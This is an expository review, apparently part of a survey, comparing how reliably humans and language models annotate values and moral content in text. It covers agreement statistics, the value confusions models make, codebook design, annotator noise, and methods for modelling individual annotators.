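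Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The question closest to value expression is whether a sentence in a party manifesto uses moral rhetoric. Others concern taxes, gun control or attacks on an opponent. Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts, as did the three researchers, who are doctoral students. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases, so that they would have no information about the task that the models lacked.

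Krippendorff's alpha among the three people ranged from 0.87 for negative campaigning to −0.02 for emotive rhetoric. Moral rhetoric was in between, at 0.46.

| | Seven studies with higher human agreement | Seven studies with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha between humans | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a human, without Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Models match the third human when the other two agree | 89% | 81% |
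| Models match the third human when the other two disagree | 66% | 65% |
| Disagreement among models when humans are unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models when humans are split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows give the chance that two labels drawn at random from the 13 models' answers will differ. This is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the models that answer yes.

Nakamura and colleagues conclude that models and people are "observationally equivalent" as coders. Under the same instructions, models agree with people about as well as people agree with one another, and both have trouble with the same texts. In the studies with lower agreement, every model except Mistral 7B did slightly better than the human benchmark, as expected from the algebra for yes-or-no labels.

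When two coders disagree on a yes-or-no question, the third breaks the tie, so the 66% means that the models sided with the majority on about two-thirds of the texts that split the panel. Guessing would give 50%. If every text divided readers 80 to 20, a model that always gave the more common answer would match the third coder 80% of the time, whether or not the other two agreed. The fall from 89% when the other two agreed to 66% when they disagreed therefore means that disagreement is concentrated in particular texts, and that those texts are hard for models too.

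Some of the difficulty came from the instructions. The researchers rewrote the codebook for a question about whether advisers to American presidents had discussed an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases. Human agreement then rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64. The two weakest models got worse, perhaps because the new instructions were more complicated.

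Five specialists labelled 20 texts each from two of the studies, and they also found some texts difficult. They agreed with one another 93% of the time when the models agreed, but only 60% of the time when the models disagreed. Researchers could therefore use disagreement among models to choose which texts people should check. The 165 crowd workers, who labelled 20 texts each, agreed with the three researchers less than the models did.

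The human benchmark was low because the coders had no training or practice round. Nakamura and colleagues accept that a trained team would probably agree more. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the codebooks, which may have produced wording that suits language models. To check for this, Nakamura and colleagues repeated the exercise on three studies with codebooks that other researchers had written. In the study of nostalgia in party politics, GPT-5.5's agreement with the original annotators was 0.54, compared with 0.56 among the annotators themselves. The best models also kept up with the annotators on the other two studies, though weaker models often didn't.

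### When the human coders have trained together

Trained coders can set a much higher benchmark. In *Agreement Is Not Quality*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) had three people and five models apply 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI platform. The people first completed three rounds of practice and discussion. For each message and pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of codes that both assigned by the number that either assigned. This overlap averaged 0.52 between people but only 0.30 between a person and a model.

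The models had failed by the usual standard. But an education researcher then compared pairs of code sets without knowing who had produced them, and preferred the human set in 51.5% of the human-model pairs that were not ties. The researcher preferred Claude Opus 4.8's codes in 59% of its comparisons with people and GPT-4o's in 40%, so the choice of model mattered more than whether a person or a model did the coding.

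The expert also disagreed with codes that the human coders had applied consistently. The coders agreed fairly well on a code for skills in English language arts. Yet when only a model or only a person had assigned this code, the expert endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the human ones. The coders had apparently settled on the same narrow reading, and a shared bias of this kind can raise an agreement score without improving the coding. For tiered scaffolding, which means adjusting support to students' levels, the expert endorsed 86% of the human uses and 27% of the models'. These are one expert's judgments on small numbers of messages, and another expert might have sided with the coders.

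Through practice and discussion, coders gain an understanding that the codebook may not contain. This understanding is like the hidden variable in the simulations by Richie and colleagues, which was available to the annotators but not to the model. It probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

Settling disagreements raises the benchmark further. In *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), three people coded transcripts in which users push back against a language model. Their alpha was 0.46 before adjudication and 0.79 after, but the second figure largely measures how consistently one person settled the disagreements, so a model compared with the adjudicated labels has to match that person's judgments.

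The same project asked three newer models, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, to rank its 17 codes by how often two readers would agree on them. Their ranking correlated with the human results at only 0.29. The three people's agreement profiles correlated with one another at 0.29 to 0.65, so there was little stable pattern to predict.

Zero-shot models have also done worse than people or trained classifiers at identifying Schwartz's values in text. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026), two annotators agreed with a kappa of 0.75 on which values a text contained, while a system built from two GPT-4.1 models agreed with human labels at about 0.62. On the ValuesML sentences, Yeste and Rosso obtained macro-F1 scores between 0.17 and 0.24 from three open models released in 2024 and 2025. Their best trained classifier scored 0.31, though it is hundreds of times smaller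 than the largest of these models.

Part of the classifier's lead must come from learning how this corpus was labelled. For instance, the ValuesML curators kept only the dominant values of each sentence, and a model given only definitions has no information about how strictly they did so. Giving the language models the whole document lowered their scores by as much as 0.044. Adding the two most relevant passages from a set of definitions and guidelines raised their scores by about 0.02. Random passages hardly helped the one language model that Yeste and Rosso tested with them. Yeste and Rosso regard the language models' scores as a lower bound because they gave the models no labelled examples.

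### Which values models confuse

On Schwartz's circle of values, mistaking benevolence for universalism is a smaller error than mistaking it for power. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, tested where models' errors fall on the circle, using 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of the ten original values. Each model picked the value that a text most clearly expressed and named two runners-up.

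Two other models made the reference labels. ValueLlama, a model specialised in values, labelled some 70,000 candidate texts, and GPT-4.1-mini also labelled 43,165 of them. The researchers kept the texts on which the two models agreed, about a third, and selected the 100 highest-scoring ones for each value. Twelve people then labelled the selected texts, with two people labelling each text. At least one of the two supported the reference label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%. The two people chose the same value for 62% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

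The 20 models that gave usable answers picked the reference value 68% of the time on average and included it among their three choices 89% of the time. The best, Gemma 4 26B, picked it 86% of the time, compared with 78% for a human annotator.

This doesn't make Gemma a better reader than people. The researchers discarded the texts on which two models disagreed, so they kept mostly texts that models find clear. The tested models may also share habits with the two that made the labels. The results allow a rough check for shared habits. The models picked the reference value for 71% of the texts where both people had confirmed it, which implies about 65% for the texts where at least one person had rejected it. The drop may be small because some of the rejections were annotators' mistakes, but it would also be small if the models shared a way of reading. The models had one disadvantage, because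 they saw only the names of the values, while the people had a guide with definitions and examples.

In about half of the models' errors (50.9%), the model chose a neighbour of the reference value on the circle. Each value has two neighbours among nine possible wrong answers, so random errors would be neighbours about 22% of the time, or 24.4% after adjusting for each model's tendency to favour certain labels. Only 6.4% of errors were the opposite value, against an expected 10.8%. When a model chose a neighbour, the reference value was among its runners-up 87.5% of the time. The models evidently place texts in roughly the right part of the circle but have trouble distinguishing adjacent values.

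The errors also have a direction:

| Confusion | How often | The reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Universalism read as benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation read as hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity read as security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition read as conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

A vague border between two values would produce errors in both directions, as with stimulation and hedonism. In the other three rows, the errors seem to go mainly in one direction. Models classified demands for equal treatment of everyone as kindness to people nearby, and respect for an inherited custom as obedience. How often this happened varied a lot by model, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labeled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence.

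One-way errors don't cancel out when researchers add up labels to describe a group. In total, the models overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. Milkova and Rudnev found a similar lean when they compared GPT-4 with experts on posts from VKontakte. Of the posts that experts assigned to conservation, GPT-4 placed 9.9% under openness to change and not under conservation. It made the opposite mistake in only 1.8% of the openness posts. For example, experts read posts about getting through hard times as a wish for stability, while GPT-4 seemed to treat them as being about personal growth. Both studies used Russian texts, so the lean may be weaker or absent in other languages. A majority vote among models that share the lean won't remove it.

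A better prompt can reduce such errors. In *Measuring Human Value Expression in Social Media Texts*, Milkova and Rudnev (2026) repeatedly revised their prompts after studying the mistakes, which brought the labels closer to those of experts. Revision is much less dependable without expert labels to check against. In an experiment reported in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), 20 people revised their prompts without such labels, and only 9 had improved their accuracy after four or more rounds.

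### Do people miss moral content, or do models see too much?

When a model marks a value that the annotators did not, an agreement score treats this as a model error, even if the annotators missed the value. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) tried to estimate whether the model or the annotators were right. It used three public collections of texts labelled for moral foundations, with more than 250,000 annotations in total: the Twitter and Reddit corpora and a set of news extracts.

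Their method treats the true label as unknown and estimates it along with every annotator's error rates. The probability that text $i$ has the true label $k$ is

$$\Pr(z_i = k) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$$

Here $\pi_k$ is how common label $k$ is, and $\theta_{j,k,y_{ij}}$ is the probability that annotator $j$ would give the label they gave if the true label were $k$. A yes from someone who rarely marks anything therefore counts for more than a yes from someone who marks everything. The researchers added each language model to the panel as one more annotator.

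By this estimate, people missed 53% of the moral content, compared with 19% for models, but models raised more false alarms (16% compared with 10%). Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick typically ranked in the top quarter of annotators for balanced accuracy, the average of the share of true cases found and the share of other texts correctly left unlabelled. But on fairness in the Reddit corpus, which only six people had labelled, DeepSeek and Llama ranked slightly below the middle.

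The ranking is partly circular, because each model's answers helped determine the truth used to score it. Suppose that care is present in a fifth of Reddit comments, and that only one of three average coders marks it in a particular comment. At the published error rates, the human labels alone give a 35% probability that care is present. If Claude also marks care, the probability rises to 77%, and if Claude does not, it falls to 3%. In close cases like this one, the model's answer largely determines the truth it is scored against. The news extracts average only 1.3 human annotations each, so the models' answers carried even more weight there, and the models ranked highest overall on those extracts.

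An independent expert provided better evidence that people miss things. The expert reviewed some posts where the models had found much more moral content than the annotators, and mostly sided with the models. But posts chosen this way can't show what the models miss, and some of the published cases are debatable. In one, a commenter urges the owner of a stolen cat to call the police. Claude marked care, fairness and authority, while no annotator had marked anything. The comment clearly shows concern for the cat, but telling someone to call the police is hardly an appeal to respect for authority.

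These corpora appeared between 2020 and 2022, so the models may have been trained on the texts, and possibly the labels, and a good score could partly reflect memorization. This is less of a concern for Nakamura and colleagues, whose labels were new even where the texts were old. It hardly applies to Liu and colleagues, who used private messages from June 2025 to June 2026 and accounts whose terms rule out training on the data. The stronger models did about as well as trained coders in that study, so good coding doesn't depend on having seen the test data.

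Models can also perform poorly on new texts. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) commissioned new dialogues from professional writers and found that single models were unreliable at predicting how people would rate replies. Neither project measured how much memory contributes, which would require comparing new texts with older ones of the same kind.

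### Whose judgments the models resemble

A model can agree well with people on average but match some people's judgments better than others'. Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, compared 11 models from 2024 or earlier with 100 American annotators on 400 rules of thumb, which are short statements about how people should behave. The models and annotators estimated how many people would agree with each rule, choosing from five answers that ranged from under 1% to over 90%. The researchers then measured how many steps each model's answer was from the most common answer in each demographic group.

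Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that the models align with younger, wealthier adults. Nine of the 11 models came closest to annotators aged 18 to 29, and the other two to those in their thirties. The income result is less consistent, since eight models came closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year, but the other three, including GPT-4o, came closest to the lowest income group.

The method may also favour groups with more annotators, whatever their opinions. The most common answer among many people is steadier than the most common answer among a few, so a model can appear closer to the larger group. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. Llama 3.1 8B was about 0.8 steps from the most common human answer with a plain prompt and about 2.5 steps away when the prompt described the options. A difference between groups would have to hold across prompts to count as a property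 of the model.

Training data is another reason to expect a slant. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which training mainly on English text skews models towards the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, possibly even when they work in other languages. If the human coders come from the same societies, their agreement with the model won't reveal the skew. Three doctoral students at Harvard, for example, could reasonably check whether a model can follow a codebook, but they would be poorly placed to judge whether it interprets a manifesto as most voters would.

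### Steady answers where readers differ

Models also tend to vary less than people do. When Milkova and Rudnev ran GPT-4 five times on the same posts, the average kappa between runs was 0.65, compared with 0.30 among three experts. All five runs come from one model, so the higher figure measures intra-annotator consistency and isn't evidence that the posts have clear meanings. The runs still provide some information about readers, since GPT-4 was more consistent on posts where all three experts saw a value than on posts where only one did.

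Different models vary more than repeated runs of one model, but their variation need not match the variation among people. On the rules of thumb, alpha was between 0.11 and 0.16 among the 11 models and −0.03 among the annotators. Galarnyk and colleagues worry that models could therefore leave out minority views. The worry is reasonable, although agreement was close to chance in both groups. Epstein and colleagues found low agreement on social media posts, both among people and between people and models.

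A researcher who relies on a single model may not notice this variation, because one model's labels don't show how much another's would differ. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) used two models to identify Schwartz's ten values in the same 588 morals that people had drawn from stories. GPT-4o identified none of the values in 35.9% of the morals, and Gemini identified none in 4.8%.

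## Why annotators disagree about values

Two people may label a sentence differently because its meaning is unclear, the codebook leaves a choice open, they hold different views, or one of them is tired. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) groups ambiguous texts, uncertain annotators, genuine disagreement and questions with several correct answers under the term "human label variation". A project that wants better labels still needs to separate these causes, because a clearer codebook removes some disagreements, while others disappear only if the project discards somebody's opinion.

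### Difficult texts

In *Mining the uncertainty patterns of humans and models*, Falk and Lapesa (2025) measured how much of the disagreement depends on the wording of the text. They used the moral foundations corpora from Twitter and Reddit and the ValueEval arguments. For every text and label, they calculated the entropy of the annotators' answers, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if they split evenly. They averaged this entropy over the labels for each text, then used a regression to predict the average from features of the text.

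| Share of disagreement explained by | ValueEval | Reddit | Twitter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity (such as length and readability) | 2.0% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Emotion and sentiment | 0.9% | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| Loaded words and names | none | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| Irony, sarcasm and storytelling | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| All features | 2.9% | 9.7% | 18.0% |

Annotators disagreed more about texts with more sentences. In the moral foundations corpora, they also disagreed more about ironic texts and less about texts that told stories, perhaps because a story makes its moral explicit. Falk and Lapesa suspect that tweets are hard to label because they are short and full of references that require background knowledge. Researchers could reduce this difficulty by showing annotators more context. They could also drop the confusing texts, but they would then learn only how people express values when they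 write clearly.

Some of the unexplained 82% to 97% may come from differences in the annotators' own values. Falk and Lapesa expect these differences to matter because people draw on their own values when they interpret a text, but the corpora contain no information about the annotators that could confirm this. Part of the unexplained share must also be chance. With only three annotators, they are about as likely to disagree as to agree on a text that 80% of people would mark, and no feature of the text can predict which will happen.

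In a second experiment, Falk and Lapesa trained the language model RoBERTa on either majority labels or soft labels, which record a two-to-one split as 0.67 instead of 1. With soft labels, the model's predicted shares were slightly closer to the human ones on all three corpora (the average gap on ValueEval fell from 0.134 to 0.122). The correlation between the model's uncertainty and human disagreement also rose, from 0.16 to 0.25 on ValueEval, from 0.29 to 0.41 on Reddit and from 0.51 to 0.54 on Twitter.

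Soft labels didn't improve every measure. F1 against the majority vote was lower by 0.005 to 0.018, and a second measure of distance improved only on ValueEval. On Reddit, the soft-label model's predictions remained uncertain for texts on which the annotators had agreed. Still, the drop in F1 was small for a model that keeps some information about how annotators split.

### Overlapping values and missing rules

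A list of values can make annotators disagree even when they understood a text in the same way. Pretnar Žagar's *Agree to Disagree* describes an exercise from a University of Helsinki project on how people talk about automation and AI. The project took 140 parliamentary speeches, 20 from each of seven collections, and kept only the sentences that mention AI. Colleagues labelled each speech with up to three values from a list of 67, and could also answer "none" or ask for more context. The project had drawn up its own list because Schwartz's lacks values such as privacy and trustworthiness.

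Only the Finnish and Slovenian speeches had more than one annotator. Agreement on them was poor by every measure except Cohen's kappa for Finnish, which was above 0.2. Pretnar Žagar gives four possible reasons, beginning with the length of the list of values. Choosing up to three values from 67 allows 50,184 combinations, so two people choosing at random would pick the same combination about 0.002% of the time. But kappa and alpha already correct for chance agreement, so the list's length alone can't explain the low scores.

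The second reason, that some of the values are nearly synonyms, is more convincing. If one annotator chooses compassion and another chooses empathy, the usual scores count this as complete disagreement. The third reason is that some annotators assigned values more readily than others. One abstained on 7 of 20 speeches, and another found values in most of those 7.

Finally, the annotators didn't know whose values to label. In one British speech, Kemi Badenoch called driving "a chore" and said many colleagues saw driverless cars as a threat to their hobby. An annotator could label her values, perhaps progress and convenience, or her colleagues' values, perhaps safety and autonomy, and could attribute independence to either side.

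The project could have fixed most of this with little effort by merging near-synonyms, stating whose values count, and giving a rule for doubtful cases. None of these changes would have required an annotator to give up a considered reading of a speech.

### Codebooks that ask for one reading

More detailed rules are an improvement only if the researchers want a single reading. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger et al., 2021) distinguishes two kinds of codebook. A *prescriptive* codebook sets out one belief for annotators to apply, so disagreement means that someone misapplied it or that the codebook has a gap. Annotators using a *descriptive* codebook give their own judgment, so their disagreement may be what the researchers want to record.

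To compare the two, they randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and had everyone label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Say whether it meets the criteria for hate speech, given a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

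Annotators given the short definition disagreed as much as those who gave their personal feelings, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided the two groups. Annotators using a value codebook with a one-line definition for each value may therefore still rely on their own views, even if the codebook's writers intended a single reading.

Because Röttger and colleagues assigned people at random, the rise in agreement almost certainly came from the guidelines. Annotators in the third group were supposed to follow these instead of their own opinions about what is hateful, so the rise doesn't mean that any of them changed their mind. This approach suits a company that needs to enforce one policy, but not a researcher who wants to know what people think.

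Many value datasets don't commit to either capturing the range of beliefs or applying one belief consistently. According to Falk and Lapesa, the annotators of the moral foundations corpora had detailed guidelines but were also encouraged to follow their intuition. Röttger and colleagues warn that datasets that leave this choice open do neither.

### Agreement reached through training

Group discussion can raise agreement too. In *Annotator in the Loop*, Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues (2024) had seven Americans label 11,973 online comments for qualities such as compassion, curiosity and moral outrage. The annotators helped refine the definitions during training, then met weekly to discuss hard cases. Their alphas were on average 0.25 higher than those in a dataset of similar size labelled by crowd workers who had no contact with the project. For curiosity, alpha was 0.63 compared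 with 0.19. The two datasets also had different comments and annotators, so the discussions may not explain the whole difference.

Schmer-Galunder and colleagues point out that alpha indicates how well an annotator aligns with the others, not how good the labels are. Suppose the annotators discuss whether a polite thank-you counts as compassion, decide that it does, and from then on agree on every thank-you. Their alpha would have risen just as much if they had decided the opposite, so the rise can't show which decision was better.

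Such a convention may also be peculiar to the group. None of the seven placed themselves at the political centre or to the right of it, so conservative readers might not share the group's idea of moral outrage. Outside checks can reveal such problems. In Liu and colleagues' study, the expert rejected most of the human uses of one code, even though the trained coders had agreed fairly well on it.

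Annotators can agree with each other more than with their own earlier ratings. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators rated 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. Their new ratings correlated with each other at 0.68, after a weak correlation in the first round. This was higher than the correlation between either annotator's first and second ratings. The 250 texts seem to have included many on which the first ratings were far apart, which would exaggerate the change. But the result shows that strong agreement in one round doesn't necessarily mean the annotators' judgments are stable.

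### Describing a text or judging it

Agreement scores can't detect a poorly chosen question, because annotators may agree perfectly on its answer. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested whether people who describe something and people who judge it against a rule give equivalent labels. They invented four rules: a dress code, a school meal policy, a policy on dogs in flats and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal.

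One group of participants saw only the features and said which were present in a picture or comment. The researchers counted the item as a violation if a participant had found any of the three. Another group saw the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then selected features as their reasons. Each of the four collections had 2,000 items, and 20 people labelled every item under each condition.

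The feature labels produced more violations in all four collections, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. The average difference was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The two procedures gave significantly different labels for 38% of all meals, 63% of the most contentious meals, and only 3.5% of all comments.

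Balagopalan and colleagues tested several explanations. The difference remained when they told the first group what the description was for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office. It also remained when they asked the second group about compliance instead of violation, and when they changed whether that group gave the verdict or the reasons first. The most likely explanation is that people give others the benefit of the doubt because a wrong verdict, unlike a wrong description, can harm someone.

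The if-then rule may add to the harshness, because one doubtful yes is enough to make an item a violation. If people wrongly tick each of three features 5% of the time, independently, they will flag 14% of harmless items as violations.

When Balagopalan and colleagues scored models against people's verdicts, those trained on the feature labels were less accurate than those trained on verdicts and wrongly found violations more often. On average, training on feature labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels or removing 50% to 95% of the data. For comments, training a small model on verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model improved accuracy by only 2.1%.

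Value labels are descriptions of this sort. A label may record that a comment attacks tradition without recording whether anyone thinks a platform should hide it. If a system will have to decide whether to hide comments, its developers can avoid the mismatch by asking annotators whether each comment should be hidden, though each new use would then need new labels.

### The same person on another day

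Even with better codebooks and questions, an annotator can label the same item differently at different times. Researchers seldom know how often this happens. In a systematic review, *Consistency is Key* found that language-processing projects rarely report intra-annotator consistency.

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) is an exception. Annotators labelled texts for techniques of social influence before and after a longer period of annotation. Agreement (alpha) was about 0.32 between different annotators and averaged 0.44 between the same annotator's two rounds. Experts agreed with their earlier labels more (0.51) than non-experts did (0.39). If alpha is read roughly as a share of variance, 0.32 is common to all annotators, only 0.12 comes from stable differences between them, and the remaining 0.56 comes from change within the same annotator. Some of that change could be improvement,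 since the annotators had practised in between.

The balance was very different for a simpler choice. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024). In the larger of two studies, 82 people completed up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice per session, with the order of the patients and their details shuffled. Participants gave their own usual answer at least 99% of the time on pairs where almost everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial pairs.

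These figures can be used to test whether disagreement comes from people answering inconsistently or from people holding different views. Answers on the most divisive pair split 53% to 47%. If every participant had been equally undecided, each person's more frequent answer would have made up only about 60% of their choices. It actually made up 86%, so most of the disagreement was between people who consistently chose different patients. A model that predicted each person's usual answer would be right about 86% of the time on this pair.

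Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people and found that participants changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Changes were more common when a participant found the choice difficult or weighed many factors. Models trained on each person's choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for participants whose answers and apparent priorities both shifted than for those whose answers and apparent priorities both stayed steady.

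Some of these changes are mistakes that rest breaks or attention checks might prevent, and others may come from reflection. Many participants came to rely on fewer factors over the sessions, perhaps because they were tired or perhaps because they had worked out what mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore mistakes, but that a record of choices isn't enough to tell them apart. Researchers would have to ask people for their reasons.

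### Separating stable opinion from noise

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a three-step method to remove individual annotators' inconsistency from test labels while keeping stable differences between people. They define a person's *primary label* as the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times.

**Estimate how often people depart from their primary label.** Call this probability $f$. For a yes-or-no question, two answers from the same person differ if exactly one of them is a departure, so the rate of self-disagreement is

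$$r = 2f(1-f), \quad \text{which gives} \quad f = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1-2r}}{2}.$$

Few datasets have many repeated labels for one item, so the method pools items on which annotators split in similar proportions. In a large collection of online comments labelled for toxicity, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments where 55% to 60% of annotators agreed on the label, which gives $f$ = 17.6%.

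**Correct the split.** Random departures pull a split towards 50 to 50, so the correction pushes it back. If a share $p$ of the labels are yes, the estimated share of people whose primary label is yes is

$$p^* = \frac{p - f}{1 - 2f},$$

with negative results set to zero. If six annotators out of ten call a comment toxic, the formula gives about 65%. (The paper's own worked example gives 54% toxic and 28% non-toxic, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

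To score the model against the corrected labels, the researchers draw at least ten new labels per item from the corrected split and calculate accuracy, recall or any other score as usual.

The correction can lead to either reading of the 80-to-20 split discussed earlier. If people depart from their primary labels 20% of the time, $p^*$ is 100% and the minority was only noise. If they never do, the split stays at 80 to 20 and the minority is a real group.

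Gordon and colleagues applied the method to an ideal model that always gives the majority label. An ordinary test would give this model a perfect score on every task.

| Task | Score | Against all individual labels | After removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of comments | AUC | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Credibility of articles | Accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | Accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
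| Which sense of a word is meant | Accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Object in a photograph | Accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |

The AUC of a real toxicity classifier fell from 0.97 to 0.73, and its recall fell from 0.83 to 0.50. Recall drops so far because many comments seem toxic to a consistent minority of annotators. A model that labels such a comment harmless matches the majority label but misses every "toxic" label from that minority.

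On toxicity, removing noise closed only about an eighth of the gap between the ideal model's score and a perfect one, which suggests that most of the disagreement was stable, but the one-eighth figure is uncertain. When Gordon and colleagues instead estimated $f$ without repeated labels, by predicting each annotator's answers from those of similar annotators, the ideal model's AUC rose to 0.81, more than a third of the way to a perfect score. They also checked the main method on comments that some annotators had labelled at least three times, which showed each person's usual answer. The correction moved the AUC only 36% of the way towards the value based on those answers, so it probably leaves a good deal of noise in the labels.

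The method also treats every departure from the usual answer as noise, even if the annotator had reconsidered or would have accepted either label. Researchers cannot apply it to a value dataset that contains only one aggregated label per text.

### Predicting which arguments divide people

A project that can't afford to have everyone label every text twice could try to predict where annotators will disagree and collect extra labels there. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, using the original ValueEval annotations. One argument in that dataset favored a multi-party political system because it would bring in fresh ideas. One annotator linked the argument to universalism, and another linked it to achievement and personal security.

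The researchers chose eight common values and the four annotators, out of 39, who had labeled the most arguments in common. They counted an argument as divisive for a value if the four did not all agree. Some of their systems predicted each annotator's labels and then checked whether the predictions differed. The others learned directly from examples of agreement and disagreement.

The direct systems had average F1 scores between 0.65 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. The systems that predicted each annotator separately scored only 0.25 to 0.36. The direct approach is probably better, since it doesn't need several correct predictions to detect one disagreement, but the gap is suspiciously large. Even a method with no predictive power should score about as well as guessing. Homayounirad and colleagues used paraphrases to balance the numbers of divisive and undivisive arguments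 for the direct systems only, so the two sets of scores may not be comparable.

Even so, the content of an argument appears to predict disagreement better than the 3% from Falk and Lapesa's regression on the same collection suggests. Their features covered length, emotion and style, but a model given the whole argument can also learn which topics and claims tend to divide these annotators, though not why they differ. Homayounirad and colleagues acknowledge that some of the disagreements are noise, and a model trained on four people's labels may flag an argument because one of them tends to label carelessly. The flags are therefore most useful for deciding which arguments to show to more people, preferably from outside the original four.

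## Predicting individual annotators instead of a single label

When people consistently read texts in different ways, a system that gives one label per text will be wrong for some readers. The alternative is to predict what each annotator would say. Fleischmann, Templeton and Boyd-Graber (2011) made an early case for this in *Modeling Diverse Standpoints in Text Classification*. They objected to training annotators to hide their standpoints and wanted researchers to "teach computers to have standpoints of their own."

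They argued that a label carries information about the annotator as well as about the author of the text. If readers' values and backgrounds affect what they notice, several readings may be equally valid. They imagined a "focus group in a box", software that predicts how different kinds of people would react to a text. Diplomats could use it to test a message without risking a crisis, and political strategists could try out campaign themes in private. The two-page paper contains no experiment. The software would only be useful if its predictions were accurate for new texts and new people. Later research has tested predictions for new texts far more than for new people.

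### Ways to represent a reader

The methods all start with a language model that turns a text into a list of numbers. They differ in how they add information about the annotator.

One method gives each annotator a separate output layer, the last step in computing a prediction. The annotators share the rest of the model, so it can learn about language from everyone's labels and about each person from their own. Another method uses fewer parameters by giving each annotator only a short list of learned numbers. In the simplest version, the list has one number per label, which makes that label more or less likely for that annotator on every text. With longer lists, similar annotators can have similar lists.

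Researchers can also put some of an annotator's earlier labels into a language model's prompt, or ask a new person a fixed set of calibration questions and use the answers as features. In jury learning, the system's operator chooses a panel of simulated annotators and combines their predicted answers into one decision.

### Strict annotators and different readings

*Learning Moral Diversity* tests separate output layers and the simplest kind of learned features on the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus. The researchers trained BERT to predict whether a given annotator would mark a tweet as upholding a moral foundation, violating it, or doing neither.

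The simple version adds three numbers for each of the 23 annotators, or 69 in all. Suppose a tweet has a 60% chance of getting the care label from a typical annotator, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. For a strict annotator, the model might multiply the odds by 0.4 on every tweet. The chance then falls to 37.5%, and the model predicts no label. This adjustment can represent an annotator who rarely marks care, but not one who marks it in tweets about hurricane victims and not in tweets about protesters. A separate output layer for each annotator can represent both, because each layer has its own weight for each of 256 features of the tweet.

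| Macro-F1 on individual labels | Same answer for everyone | Three numbers per annotator | Separate output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.674 | 0.702 | 0.751 |
| Fairness | 0.697 | 0.711 | 0.749 |
| Loyalty | 0.621 | 0.643 | 0.700 |
| Authority | 0.573 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| Purity | 0.563 | 0.627 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.626 | 0.668 | 0.728 |

These scores include the easy task of recognising that a foundation is absent. Excluding that task, the three averages are about 0.47, 0.53 and 0.62, so the gain from modelling annotators is larger than in the table.

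It's less clear what the model learned about the annotators. The researchers replaced the 69 learned numbers with a count of how often each annotator used each label, and the results were about as good. They conclude that the model captured more than label frequencies, because the learned numbers differ in size from the counts. But if the extra information doesn't improve predictions, there is little reason to call it a moral perspective. An annotator may use a label rarely because they have a narrow idea of purity, or because they are cautious about ticking boxes.

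Label frequencies can't explain the further gain from separate output layers. Part of that gain probably reflects real differences in how people read particular content, but part may come from how the tweets were divided among annotators. The corpus covers seven topics and some annotators never labelled a tweet in common, so an annotator's identity is a clue to a tweet's topic. A model could benefit from that clue even if all 23 annotators read tweets the same way. Topic can't easily explain every difference between annotators, though. Two who had labelled similar tweets both leaned towards marking harm and away from marking care, but they leaned in opposite directions on fairness.

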